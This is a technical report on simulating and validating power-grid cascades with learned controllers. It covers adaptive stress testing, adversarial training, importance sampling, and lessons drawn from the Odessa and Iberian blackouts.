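|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Updates continuously | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Updates continuously, with one large change allowed at the lockdown | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Corrected from Italian data only | 4.11% | 6.09% |

The best single model cut the first month's error by more than 40%, but the error was still about twice the normal level. The researchers also gave that model the date of the break, which a controller in a cascade may not have. Italy's lockdown had begun a week earlier, and a correction learned from Italian data gave the best forecasts on the first two days. By the second month, that correction was worse than none, because Italian demand had recovered faster.

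A controller's learning is harder to simulate than that of these demand-forecasting models because its mistakes, unlike theirs, change the data it learns from.

### How learning goes wrong

If a blackout also disables the meter that reports it, the town's learner never receives the signal to raise its disconnection, so the policy stays at 5 MW and the town goes dark in all four events. Ali and colleagues guard against bad data with five checks. One of them limits each reading to a plausible range, and when the reading that the forecaster should learn from is missing, the program substitutes the last forecast, so the network learns nothing from a failed sensor. In a disruption, however, a true reading can be so extreme that a range check like this alters it. The simulation should therefore pass its measurements through the same checks before the learner uses them.

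A controller retrained during a disruption can forget how to handle normal operation, because training on new conditions changes weights that the network needs for the old ones. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to park in four layouts in turn, which differed only in the angle of the parking space. Its success in each layout fell as soon as training moved on to the next. A method that discourages changes to weights important for earlier layouts reduced the forgetting but did not stop it.

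Forgetting is a particular problem when the disruption ends. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a dissertation on systems that learn while operating, found that each switch between disrupted and normal data caused a new disruption, and that these grew worse over time. Suppose the updates to the town's policy raise its output at every demand, not only at 120 MW. After two blackouts, the policy disconnects 20 MW of customers on an ordinary day at 90 MW. A simulation that stops when the power returns would miss this later disconnection.

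Engineers often reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, as *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) does when it adapts a power-flow model to outages. But the learner must also stay within its safety limits while it changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on simulated robots, some of which repeatedly lost and regained a leg. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the limits and retain what they had learned about earlier conditions, even though the learner received information about when conditions changed.

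Retraining on disruptions may not improve control during them. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) compares traffic-signal policies trained with and without random road incidents. On a grid of streets, training with incidents worsened all but one of the learned methods.

When several controllers learn during a disruption, the simulation must include the timing of each one's updates as well as its update rule. Suppose two controllers each serve half of the town's customers and start by disconnecting 5 MW each. After a blackout, each raises its disconnection by 10 MW. If together they disconnect at least 10 MW too much, each lowers its own by 10 MW. At a demand of 120 MW, they disconnect 10 MW in total in the first event, which is too little to prevent a blackout, then 30 MW in the second and 10 MW again in the third. The town therefore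 loses power in every other event. A single controller with the same rule would settle at 25 MW. Two controllers that took turns to update would settle at 20 MW after one blackout.

Learners can also affect one another through the data they share. In the hotels, the forecaster learns from temperatures that the valves affect. Ali and colleagues have designed a version that would also feed the forecasts to the valve controller, but they have not enabled it. A modeller should ask which of these connections are active in the installed system.

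Retraining can go wrong when it ignores how the controller's own actions affect the data. Ali and colleagues trained their first valve controller in a simulator built from a building's records. The old control system had opened the valves when rooms were hot, so for some rooms the simulator reproduced the link between open valves and heat but not the cooling that the valves caused. The town's learner could make a similar mistake. After it starts to disconnect 25 MW, its records show a demand of 120 MW and no blackout. If the learning rule ignores the disconnection, it will treat 120 MW as harmless, and the learner will return to disconnecting less.

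### Bounding a learner whose weights are unknown

A modeller who can't reproduce the learning may still be able to limit its effects. Suppose all that is known is that the town's policy starts at 5 MW and that one update, after each event, can change its disconnection at 120 MW by at most 10 MW in either direction:

| Event | Possible disconnection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 MW | Blackout |
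| 2 | 0 to 15 MW | Blackout |
| 3 | 0 to 25 MW | Unknown |
| 4 | 0 to 35 MW | Unknown |
| 5 | 0 to 40 MW | Unknown |

The town needs 20 MW, so with the limit on each update it loses power twice, whatever the policy learns. From the fifth event on, the range is no narrower than the equipment's limits. A looser limit of 20 MW per update would let the policy keep the town supplied at the second event, but one bad update could then undo what the policy had learned.

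Limits on the weights are harder to use. In Ali and colleagues' forecaster, a corrupt reading can move each weight by at most a fixed step, however large the error. Over a ten-hour disruption with an update every five minutes, each weight stays within 120 steps of its starting value. The modeller could give these ranges to the programs that compute behaviour envelopes, but with about 14,000 weights the envelope would probably be too wide to be useful. Huang and colleagues' design is easier to bound because only the latent vector changes. The programs can treat that vector as another uncertain input to a network with known weights.

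Some learning rules discourage large changes but don't prevent them. Ali and colleagues' nightly training, for example, penalises a new policy for departing from the actions of the one in use. Once the new policy is in use, it becomes the reference for the next night, so small changes can add up.

A limit on actions, like a safety filter, holds whatever the controller's weights are. In the hotels, a fixed rule lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per decision, so going from closed to fully open takes at least ten decisions. In the town, a rule outside the network could require the controller to disconnect at least 100(ρ − 1) MW and at most 10 MW more than that. At a demand of 120 MW, the town would then lose 20 to 30 MW in every event, including the first, and keep its water supply.

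Such a rule depends on a correct measurement of ρ and must not itself change through learning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes limits for a self-driving car that change with current and predicted traffic and with the remaining safety budget. If a grid controller had limits like these, the modeller would have to simulate them too, or use the widest range those limits could ever allow.

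## Searching for controller failures that start a cascade

So far, the town has always faced the same disruption, in which a neighbouring substation fails and demand jumps to 120 MW. A modeller studying a real region doesn't know in advance which disruptions will expose a flaw in a controller, and simulating random ones is a slow way to find out.

Suppose the town has its original policy and no backup controller, and demand in a randomly chosen hour is normally distributed with a mean of 85 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW. The policy fails whenever demand exceeds 110 MW, which happens in about 0.6% of hours, so random simulation produces one blackout in about 161 runs. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² random samples, or about 16,000 runs for the town. At 15 minutes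 a run, which is typical of a slow grid simulator, one processor would need more than five months.

### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for an input sequence that makes a system violate a requirement. The modeller first turns the requirement into a score that is positive when the system meets it with some margin and negative when the system violates it. For a grid, the score could be the smallest value of 1 − ρ on any line during the run. An optimisation program then simulates some disturbances and uses the score to pick new ones that should lower it, repeating this until the score is negative or time runs out. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that such methods can handle much larger systems than formal proofs can, but generally can't prove that a system has no failures.

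In the town, a natural score is the spare capacity of the lines after the controller has acted:

score = 100 − demand + load disconnected (in MW)

The score is 15 at a demand of 85 MW and −15 at 120 MW. Between 100 and 110 MW, the policy disconnects exactly the right amount of load, so the score stays at zero. A search that moves in small steps stops at 100 MW, because no nearby demand gives a lower score, and misses the failures above 110 MW.

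Above 110 MW the score falls as demand rises, so a search for the lowest score ends at the highest demand the modeller allows. A search for the greatest load lost ends there too, because a blackout cuts off the town's whole demand. Both searches return demands above 120 MW, which occur in about 0.02% of hours, and miss the much more common failures just above 110 MW. Searches for the worst N-k outage also ignore likelihood.

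### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. It treats the simulator as a black box, so the program only has to be able to reset it, advance it by one step and check whether the run has ended. At each step, an adversary, which is a program trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a disturbance x, such as a change in demand or a failed sensor. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. If the run ends without a failure, it also returns the miss distance d, a measure of how close the run came to one. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

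- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if the run ends without a failure, and
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward. The method works only if every failure earns more than any run without one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) ensures this by giving a failure a reward of 0 and any other run a large fixed penalty, plus an optional term for the miss distance.

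The town example needs the fixed penalty. If the miss distance is the lines' spare capacity, it is zero at 105 MW, so without the penalty an uneventful hour at that demand would score higher than any blackout. In the table, the penalty is 100 and log-likelihood is relative to that of the most likely demand, 85 MW, which gives −(demand − 85)²/200.

| Demand | Result | Load lost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
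| 85 MW | Lines hold | 0 MW | −115 |
| 105 MW | Lines hold | 5 MW | −102 |
| Just above 110 MW | Blackout | 110 MW | −3.1 |
| 120 MW | Blackout | 120 MW | −6.1 |
| 140 MW | Blackout | 140 MW | −15.1 |

The reward is highest just above 110 MW, so the search finds the demand at which the policy begins to fail. A demand of 110 MW is about 20 times as likely as 120 MW and 160,000 times as likely as 140 MW.

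A long run has many steps, and the adversary has to choose a disturbance at each one. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are possible disturbances. From each state s that it has already visited, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) is the average total reward after choosing x in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, x) is the number of times the program chose x there. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. When the program reaches a new state, it finishes the run with random disturbances and updates Q along the path.

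Tree search normally has to return to earlier states, which is difficult if the simulator doesn't expose them. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the adversary choose the seeds of the random-number generator instead of the disturbances. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier state by replaying them. This method suits a co-simulation of several sectors, where no single program holds the whole state, but it requires every simulator to take its random numbers from seeds that the search controls.

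Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their search found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. Most failures combined several unlikely events, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system told all three to follow the same climb rate because it coordinated them in pairs. Its developers already knew about this flaw.

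A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards the search for finding a failure in one but not the other. With 2,700 starting encounters for each comparison, it found 28 failures of ACAS X that its predecessor avoided, and 39 failures of the predecessor that ACAS X avoided. A modeller could use this variant to compare a policy with its surrogate. In the town, it would find that the policy fails just above 110 MW but the fitted line does not, so the fitted line makes the cascade estimate too low.

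### Adversaries for simulated grids

Research on power grids has mostly rewarded adversaries only for the damage they cause. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary against policies that had won Grid2Op competitions. The adversary's reward was the negative of the grid policy's reward. It could disconnect one line every 50 steps, chosen from about a sixth of the lines. Pan, Lee and colleagues left out lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

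They then included the adversary's attacks in further training of one of the winning policies, a method called adversarial training. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps the policy survived on a 36-substation grid, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

| Attacks during the test | Original policy | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Random lines | 65 | 308 |
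| Random, weighted towards heavily loaded lines | 44 | 419 |
| Learned adversary | 46 | 333 |

Adversarial training helped against every kind of attack, but even the improved policy lasted little more than a day against the learned adversary. Training against random attacks gave no protection against that adversary, and those runs lasted 24 steps on average. A learned search isn't always worth the effort. On this grid, random attacks weighted towards heavily loaded lines did as much damage to the original policy as the learned adversary did. On the 14-bus grid, however, the learned adversary cut survival to 160 steps, compared with 322 for the weighted random attacks.

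An adversary trained against one winning policy also reduced another's survival from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues conclude that the adversary had learned which lines are critical rather than weaknesses specific to one policy. A modeller without the installed policy could therefore search with a substitute, but some of the failures found this way may be due to a weak grid that no controller could save. Running an expert program on each failure would separate these from failures caused by the controller.

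Eric Veith's group trains the attacker and the defender together. According to the University of Oldenburg's *putting smart agents through their paces*, he began this work in 2018 at OFFIS, an institute for information technology, and the attacker can simulate extreme weather or a surge in demand as well as a cyberattack. In the first demonstration, described in *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, the attacker pushed voltages above 1.05 times their normal value despite the defender's efforts. This is weak evidence about real controllers because both programs were very simple, the example grid was small, and the defender acted on a different average voltage from the attacker's.

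The group's later design is more relevant to cascades between sectors. *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (2020) gives an example with five attackers. Three control equipment in the power grid, one has access to the data network, and one bids in the electricity market. The experimenter defines the reward, and the attackers need no knowledge of any sector. According to the university, the original system gave no information about how it arrived at its results, so a modeller would have to replay each failure to find out which disturbance mattered.

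More recent work applies adversarial training to other equipment. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung, 2026) reports that a controller trained this way kept voltages stable under simulated attacks on local networks. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tests wind-farm controllers against adversaries that falsify sensor readings. Under the worst attack, a controller trained in an "arms race" with its adversaries produced 8% more power than the baseline, while two controllers trained by other methods produced 32% and 39% less.

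A controller that withstands one adversary may still fail against another. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a grid controller that completed 189 of 208 held-out scenarios in a 2026 competition, mainly through optimisation and short simulations. Its simulations ignore unannounced outages, and it withholds some lines, reducing the grid's redundancy. The paper warns that an attacker that targets a different line could exploit this, and proposes training against several adversaries. If a vendor has trained a policy against one adversary, the modeller should search for failures with a different adversary, because training will already have removed many of the failures that the vendor's adversary could find.

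### Scoring a cascade across sectors

The search needs a single number to optimise, even when the cascade affects power, water and transport. One approach is to set a threshold for the total loss, as *Rare-Event Simulation for Distribution Networks* (2017) does by defining its rare event as total unserved demand above a set level. For a region with three emergency generators for its pumps, the event could be four or more towns without pumping.

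The miss distance needs careful choice, because many consequences stay at zero until late in a cascade. In the town, hours without water are zero for any blackout shorter than six hours, so a five-hour blackout gets the same score as no blackout. The lowest tank level during the run is a better score, because it falls from the first hour of a blackout.

When several sectors have requirements, the modeller can divide each margin by a typical value and use the smallest result. Suppose the town should lose no more than 30 MW and always keep at least one hour of water in its tank. A ten-hour blackout at 120 MW misses the first target by 90 MW and the second by five hours of supply. Dividing the power margin by 30 MW gives −3. Dividing the water margin by one hour gives −5, but dividing it by the tank's six hours gives −0.8. The search would concentrate on water if the modeller used one hour and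 on power if the modeller used six. Running a separate search for each sector, as well as one for the combined score, makes this choice visible.

The probabilities of the disturbances matter as much as the score. Suppose demand has the same distribution in all ten towns, and the log-likelihood of one town reaching 110 MW is −3.1. If the towns' demands are independent, the log-likelihood of all ten reaching 110 MW is −31, so the search will treat a regional blackout as extremely unlikely. If the demands rise and fall together in hot weather, it is still −3.1. A modeller who wrongly assumes independence may therefore miss the most important cascade.

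The same problem arises when the disturbances are other people's decisions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision-avoidance system with an adversary that steers two other ships. The adversary's reward discourages abrupt changes of course, but it also guides the ships towards an interception. Because the reward doesn't measure how often real ships sail such routes, the collisions the adversary finds are plausible but not necessarily the most likely.

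### From failures to a probability

The share of searches that find a failure is not the probability of failure, because the adversary chose the disturbances. In the ship tests, the adversary caused a collision in 66.8% of cases on average, which isn't the collision rate at sea. Importance sampling, which blackout modellers use for hidden relay failures, converts search results into a probability.

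The modeller draws disturbances from a new distribution q, centred on the failures the search found, and gives each run a weight that corrects for this:

failure probability ≈ (1/N) Σ (p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the run fails, 0 if not)

Here p is the real distribution of the disturbances and N is the number of runs. For the town, q could be a normal distribution with a mean of 110 MW and the same standard deviation of 10 MW. About half the runs then end in a blackout, each with a weight of at most 0.044. Reaching an error of 10% takes about 285 runs instead of 16,000. The same weights give an average load lost of 113 MW per blackout.

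Centring q on the greatest loss would work badly. With a mean of 140 MW, only about six of the 285 runs would have a demand between 110 and 120 MW, the range that accounts for 96% of blackouts, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on those six.

Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, automatically find a suitable sampling distribution q for faults on the 118-bus grid. In each of 15 rounds, their program simulates 200 faults, keeps the 20 with the longest total overload on the monitored lines, and makes similar faults slightly more likely in the next round. It then fixes q and draws new faults for the estimate. They estimate a probability of about 0.2% that a fault causes more than ten seconds of total overload. This took 15,500 simulations, including the 3,000 used to find q, compared with 50,000 for random sampling. Almada and colleagues caution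 that their results do not establish that the two methods are equally precise.

The choice of model affected the estimated probability far more than the choice of sampling method. Removing the random variation assumed on the faulted line lowered the estimate to about two in a million. This figure was not presented as precise, and the assumed variation was not fitted to measurements. Importance sampling reduces the computation an estimate needs, but it can't correct a wrong model of the disturbances or the grid.

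It also can't account for failures that q almost never samples. Suppose the town's policy has a second flaw that makes it disconnect 40 MW whenever demand is below 60 MW. Demand is that low in another 0.6% of hours, but a distribution centred on 110 MW would almost never sample those hours. The estimate would then be half the true value, with nothing in the results to show the error. Drawing half the runs from the original distribution, and adjusting the weights to match, reduces this risk. About three of 1,000 runs would then trigger the second flaw.

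Methods that look for varied failures also help. *AutoODD* (2025) combines a language model with a statistical model of performance to map where the tested controller fails. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains a network to generate failures and measures how varied and realistic they are as well as how often they occur.

Subset simulation divides a rare event into more common steps. In the town, demand exceeds 95 MW in 16% of hours. It exceeds 105 MW in 14% of those, and 110 MW in 27% of the hours above 105 MW. Multiplying the three shares shows that demand exceeds 110 MW in 0.6% of all hours, and each share is much easier to measure than that final probability. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, found that engineers already use similar methods but have difficulty when a scenario has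 many variables. A model of several sectors would pose the same difficulty because hundreds of demands and components can vary.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can find no failures because the controller is safe or because the search is poor. Lee and colleagues write that when their program returned an encounter without a near-collision, they couldn't tell which was the reason. Sitorus and colleagues report examples of both. In one case, the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the tested ship, and in a second, none of their possible routes met its route in a way that allowed a collision. In another, two of the three training methods found no collision, but the third found one that involved a sharp turn.

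Changing the controller can also make an existing search ineffective. When Sitorus and colleagues replaced the collision-avoidance system with one that turned to port instead of starboard, the share of cases in which their adversary caused a collision fell from 68% to 19%. After the adversary trained against both versions, the share rose to 55%, so the 19% figure had made the new system look safer than it was. A modeller therefore has to repeat the adversary's training, as well as the search, whenever the vendor retrains the policy.

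Random tests without a failure are easier to interpret. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a standard estimate that starts from complete ignorance of the failure probability:

(failures + 1) / (runs + 2)

After 100 random hours without a blackout, this formula gives a blackout probability of about 1% for the town, reasonably close to the true 0.6%. It assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. It doesn't apply to the runs of a search, because the program chooses each one using the results of earlier runs.

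The modeller can test how well a search detects flaws by planting some in copies of the policy and counting how many it finds. In the town, one copy could start to fail at 105 MW and another at 115 MW. The falsification search that stops at 100 MW would miss both, so finding no flaw in the real policy would be no evidence that it is safe above 100 MW.

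## Checking the simulation when there are no data from extreme states

A failure that a search finds in a simulator is a real danger only if the simulator is right about the grid, the relays and the controller. Engineers check this by verifying that the code solves its equations correctly, then validating that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. Modellers can always verify a cascade model, because verification needs no data from the real world. Validation needs observations, and there are almost none of a learned controller during a cascade.

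Verifying the town's model takes minutes. At a demand of 120 MW, the program should match the hand calculation, with a cut of 5 MW, 57.5 MW on each line and a loss of 120 MW. In a larger model, the modeller also checks that generation equals demand plus losses at every step, that shorter physics steps give the same cascade, and that the embedded policy reproduces its owner's recorded actions. A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong, for example because the real lines trip at 62 MW and the model assumes 50 MW.

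### Testing the parts separately

Most parts of a cascade model also operate on ordinary days, so the modeller can validate them one at a time.

| Part | Evidence | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Measured flows and voltages, especially while a line is out for maintenance | Voltages and frequencies far from normal |
| Protection | Settings read from the installed devices, and test signals sent into them | Hidden failures, and settings that somebody changes later |
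| The policy's input pipeline | Recorded sensor data, processed by the model and compared with the inputs that the installed controller received | Missing and extreme readings |
| The policy in moderate disturbances | Logs of its actions after the loss of a single line | Its actions in unseen states |

Ordinary records from the town can confirm that the two lines share the demand equally, a relay test can confirm that they trip above 50 MW, and the controller's log can confirm the cuts it makes when demand is between 100 and 110 MW. These checks validate everything in the model except the policy's action at 120 MW, and the result depends on that action.

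### Odessa, where accepted models missed the event

The inverters at solar and wind farms follow programmed controls, and the farms' owners give grid operators simulation models of them. On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, causing a fault that a breaker cleared within a twentieth of a second. The plant lost 192 MW. According to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), solar farms up to 200 miles away then cut their output by 1,112 MW and wind farms by 36 MW, for a total loss of 1,340 MW. The farms' own controls and protection reduced their output, and the fault itself did not disconnect any of the farms.

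The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had studied faults of this kind with its planning and real-time models, but none of the studies identified the loss of solar and wind output, which made up 86% of the total loss. This was partly because of the type of simulation they used. Conventional planning programs advance in steps of a quarter of a cycle and simplify an inverter's fastest controls. They can accurately represent only one of the nine causes of solar farm trips that NERC lists from this event and earlier ones. Electromagnetic transient simulation, which is far more detailed, can represent eight.

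More detailed models would not have been enough, however. The operator already had them for 15 of the 18 affected solar farms, but nobody had validated them, and they appeared to lack protection functions that the manufacturers had built into the inverters. The operator's standard quality tests had also not revealed that several farms would trip. NERC distinguishes models that leave out a function from models whose settings differ from those of the installed equipment. The line fitted to the town's log leaves out a function because it has no second unit, while a model that lets the town's lines carry 55 MW has a setting that doesn't match the equipment.

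Correcting a model after one event doesn't validate it for the next. ERCOT (2022) compares the 2021 disturbance with another near Odessa a year later. One solar farm lost 150 MW in 2021 because its inverters tripped on a loss of synchronism with the grid. That trip function was then disabled, but in 2022 the farm lost 133 MW because a different function reacted to a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave. A model corrected only for the first cause would have predicted no loss. Conventional programs can represent the second cause, though not the first, so the limits of the software don't explain a failure to predict the 2022 loss.

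These inverters ran code that their manufacturers could read. When a learned controller acts unexpectedly, engineers may reproduce the wrong action by running the neural network again, but they won't find a line of code that explains it.

### The Iberian blackout and the gap between rules and settings

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by rising voltage, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Spanish rules required the grid to survive the loss of 3,000 MW of generation after a fault. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, reconstructed the state of the grid three minutes before the collapse. In his simulation, the grid could tolerate losing only 1,268 MW, measured at one substation in the south. In reality, three events disconnected 1,635 MW in about 21 seconds. If the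 operator had not switched lines and voltage-control equipment in the preceding half hour, the simulated grid could have tolerated losing 2,964 MW.

Endesa and Iberdrola, two electricity companies with an interest in who was blamed, commissioned Rouco's study. His margin and the 3,000 MW rule also describe different tests, since no fault started this collapse. Even so, the figures show how far a grid can move from the conditions planners assumed.

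Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that some generators had overvoltage protection set below the required limits, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not observe, also disconnected. A simulation that used the required settings would have kept many of these generators running.

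The automatic schemes that disconnect customers in an emergency worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, not a rapid rise in voltage.

Smaller disturbances before the blackout had given some warning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the same two companies sponsored, reports that on 22 April voltage in south-west Spain rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and protection systems disconnected equipment. A modeller could have tested a simulation on that evening's data. The expert panel that investigated the blackout recommended that grid companies examine every unexpected generator trip, which would supply data for more such tests.

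### Reproducing past blackouts

The most obvious check on a cascade model is to reproduce a known blackout. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) does this with a dynamic model of a 39-bus test grid and publishes the code. The result shows that the proposed mechanism can produce such a cascade, but it can't show how many megawatts the real grid could have lost, because the test grid is different and much smaller.

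Records of a blackout are often incomplete. EPRI notes that many of the devices that tripped early had no high-resolution recordings, and that some of the available information conflicts. The expert panel recommended a standard procedure for saving a common grid model immediately after a major event. When learned controllers are in service, the saved data should also include the installed version of each policy, its memory and the inputs it received.

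Different models can reproduce the same event. Suppose the town had a blackout at a demand of 115 MW, before it installed the controller. Each line carried 57.5 MW, so a model whose lines trip above 50 MW reproduces the blackout, and so does one whose lines trip above 55 MW. At a demand of 108 MW, each line carries 54 MW, and only the first model predicts a blackout. An evening when the town met that demand without the controller and without a blackout would therefore rule out the first model.

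The modeller can make this check stricter by keeping one event out of the calibration and then predicting it. A successful prediction validates only the controllers that were in service at the time. If people and conventional relays ran the grid during the blackout, the check gives no evidence about a policy installed later.

### Matching the statistics of real cascades

Modellers can compare many simulated cascades with historical records instead of trying to reproduce one event. Large blackouts are rare, but they occur more often than engineers would expect from the frequency of small ones. Meyur cites an analysis of more than 400 US blackouts between 1984 and 1999 that found this pattern, known as a heavy tail. The blackouts simulated by a realistic model should show the same pattern.

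The best-known example is OPA, a blackout model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the universities of Wisconsin and Alaska. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the program disconnects random lines, readjusts generation using the DC approximation, and lets overloaded lines fail at random. It repeats these last two steps until no more lines fail. Over simulated years, demand grows and engineers respond to the blackouts.

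Researchers validated OPA against historical statistics on a 1,553-bus model of the western North American grid, using parameters from that region. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) then compared how far 16,788 simulated cascades spread across the network with how far cascades spread in a utility's records. A real line can trip, reconnect and trip again, but OPA removes each line only once per cascade, so the comparison has to leave out repeated outages.

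*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) added weather to the same model and matched the recorded distribution of load lost well. The researchers chose one weather parameter by fitting the model to the recorded number of outages in weather-related cascades, so a match on that number is no evidence for the model. The match on load lost is better evidence.

A model can roughly match the long-run frequency of blackout sizes without having the right mechanism. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) also obtains heavy tails, in simulations that start from 8,760 hourly states of the German grid, but it traces them to the sizes of cities rather than to growing demand and engineers' responses. Two models that explain the tail differently could predict different effects from a new controller.

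Historical statistics also describe the grid as people operated it, so they can't show the larger blackouts that a policy shared by many towns may cause.

### Comparing independent simulators

Modellers who can't compare a simulator with historical data usually compare it with a second simulator. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) explains that its simulated cascades can't be compared directly with historical ones because the grids and initiating events differ. It compares general patterns instead, including the heavy tail and the early acceleration of real cascades. It then runs several generator settings through another simulator that uses an entirely different method, and tests some of its main assumptions separately.

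When simulators agree, a coding error or a peculiarity of one method is less likely. ENTSO-E's *SPD dynamic model v2* (2024) describes a model of the European grid and compares its behaviour in two commercial programs. This is a good test of the programs, but not of the data they share. An IEEE working group has called for test cases designed for cascading failures, which would make such comparisons more useful.

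The check is weaker still when one simulator is a simplified copy of the other. Qi and colleagues validated their fast cascade model against the output of a more detailed version of OPA on a 118-bus grid. This shows that the fast model reproduces the detailed model's behaviour, including any errors.

In the town, if two teams each fitted a straight line to the controller's log, their simulators would agree, and both would miss the blackout. The difference between simulators is therefore a minimum estimate of the modelling uncertainty.

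### Testing the real controller

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control device to a computer that simulates the grid in real time and supplies the device's sensor signals. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* describes inverters that tripped during faults because they drove their current above its rating. The manufacturer wrote an algorithm to prevent this, and hardware-in-the-loop tests confirmed that it worked. But a technician had to install it at each site, and only farms that asked for the update received it. A simulation that used the tested algorithm for every farm would have been wrong about the farms without the update.

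This test can show how a learned controller behaves in extreme states that are missing from the historical record. Engineers can set the simulated demand in the town to 120 MW and observe that the device disconnects 5 MW. They don't need the network's weights, and the result includes the effects of the device's delays, built-in rules and treatment of missing data. The result applies only to the software version and states they tested, and errors in the simulated grid can still affect any test that runs for more than one decision.

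A staged test uses the real system. Engineers can't safely raise the town's demand to 120 MW, but they can send the controller a false reading of 120 MW when demand is 90 MW. The controller then disconnects 5 MW of customers while the lines stay well within their limits. At worst, 40 MW of customers lose power for a few minutes. The test also checks the switches and the link to them, but not the sensors, which a storm might damage.

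Staged tests are well suited to equipment that operators rarely use in real operation. After the Iberian blackout, attempts to restart the grid from local power plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. The expert panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years.

### Expert review

Experienced engineers can notice that a model omits a whole mechanism, which no comparison of numbers inside the model will reveal. But their warnings may be ignored, as the Odessa case shows. NERC had already published four reports on similar events in California, as well as guidelines that most plant owners knew about but did not follow.

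Experts are less reliable about failures nobody has seen before, as the Iberian defence plans show. They also can't turn an impression that a model is sound into a probability. A review is more productive if the reviewers receive a list of small unexplained events, such as generator trips, and ask whether the model could produce each one.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Engineers who test a controller many times without a failure can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, it is

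0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, 300 tests would all pass at most about 5% of the time. So 300 tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The 1% bound applies only to events drawn in the same way as the tests. The town's policy fails in about 0.6% of randomly chosen hours, so it has a 15% chance of passing 300 random tests, and the bound would be correct. But suppose the neighbouring substation is out of service in one hour in 1,000, and demand always reaches 120 MW when it is, so the policy fails in all of those hours. About three-quarters of sets of 300 random hours would contain none of them. To bound the failure rate at 1% during these outages,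 engineers need 300 tests of them.

The tests must also be independent. Testing ten copies of one policy in the same heatwave does not provide ten independent tests. If a vendor retrains the policy after each failure and repeats the same scenarios until all 300 succeed, those successes are no evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because the scenarios have become training data.

### Reporting an estimate that nobody can validate

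A modeller who can't validate an estimate can still report it in a form that others can check and use. The report should list the assumptions, with the evidence for each, and separate measured quantities from those adjusted to fit past events. It should give a range rather than a single figure, and state what produces the range. It should identify the findings that would change if the controller behaved differently.

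The town's results could look like this:

| Finding | Does it depend on the controller? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| If one line fails when demand is above 90 MW, the town loses power | No, because the controller can disconnect at most 40 MW and the other line carries only 50 MW | Line ratings and relay tests |
| At 120 MW with both lines working, the town loses between 20 and 120 MW | Yes, the town loses power if the controller disconnects less than 20 MW | None at this demand; a staged test would settle it |
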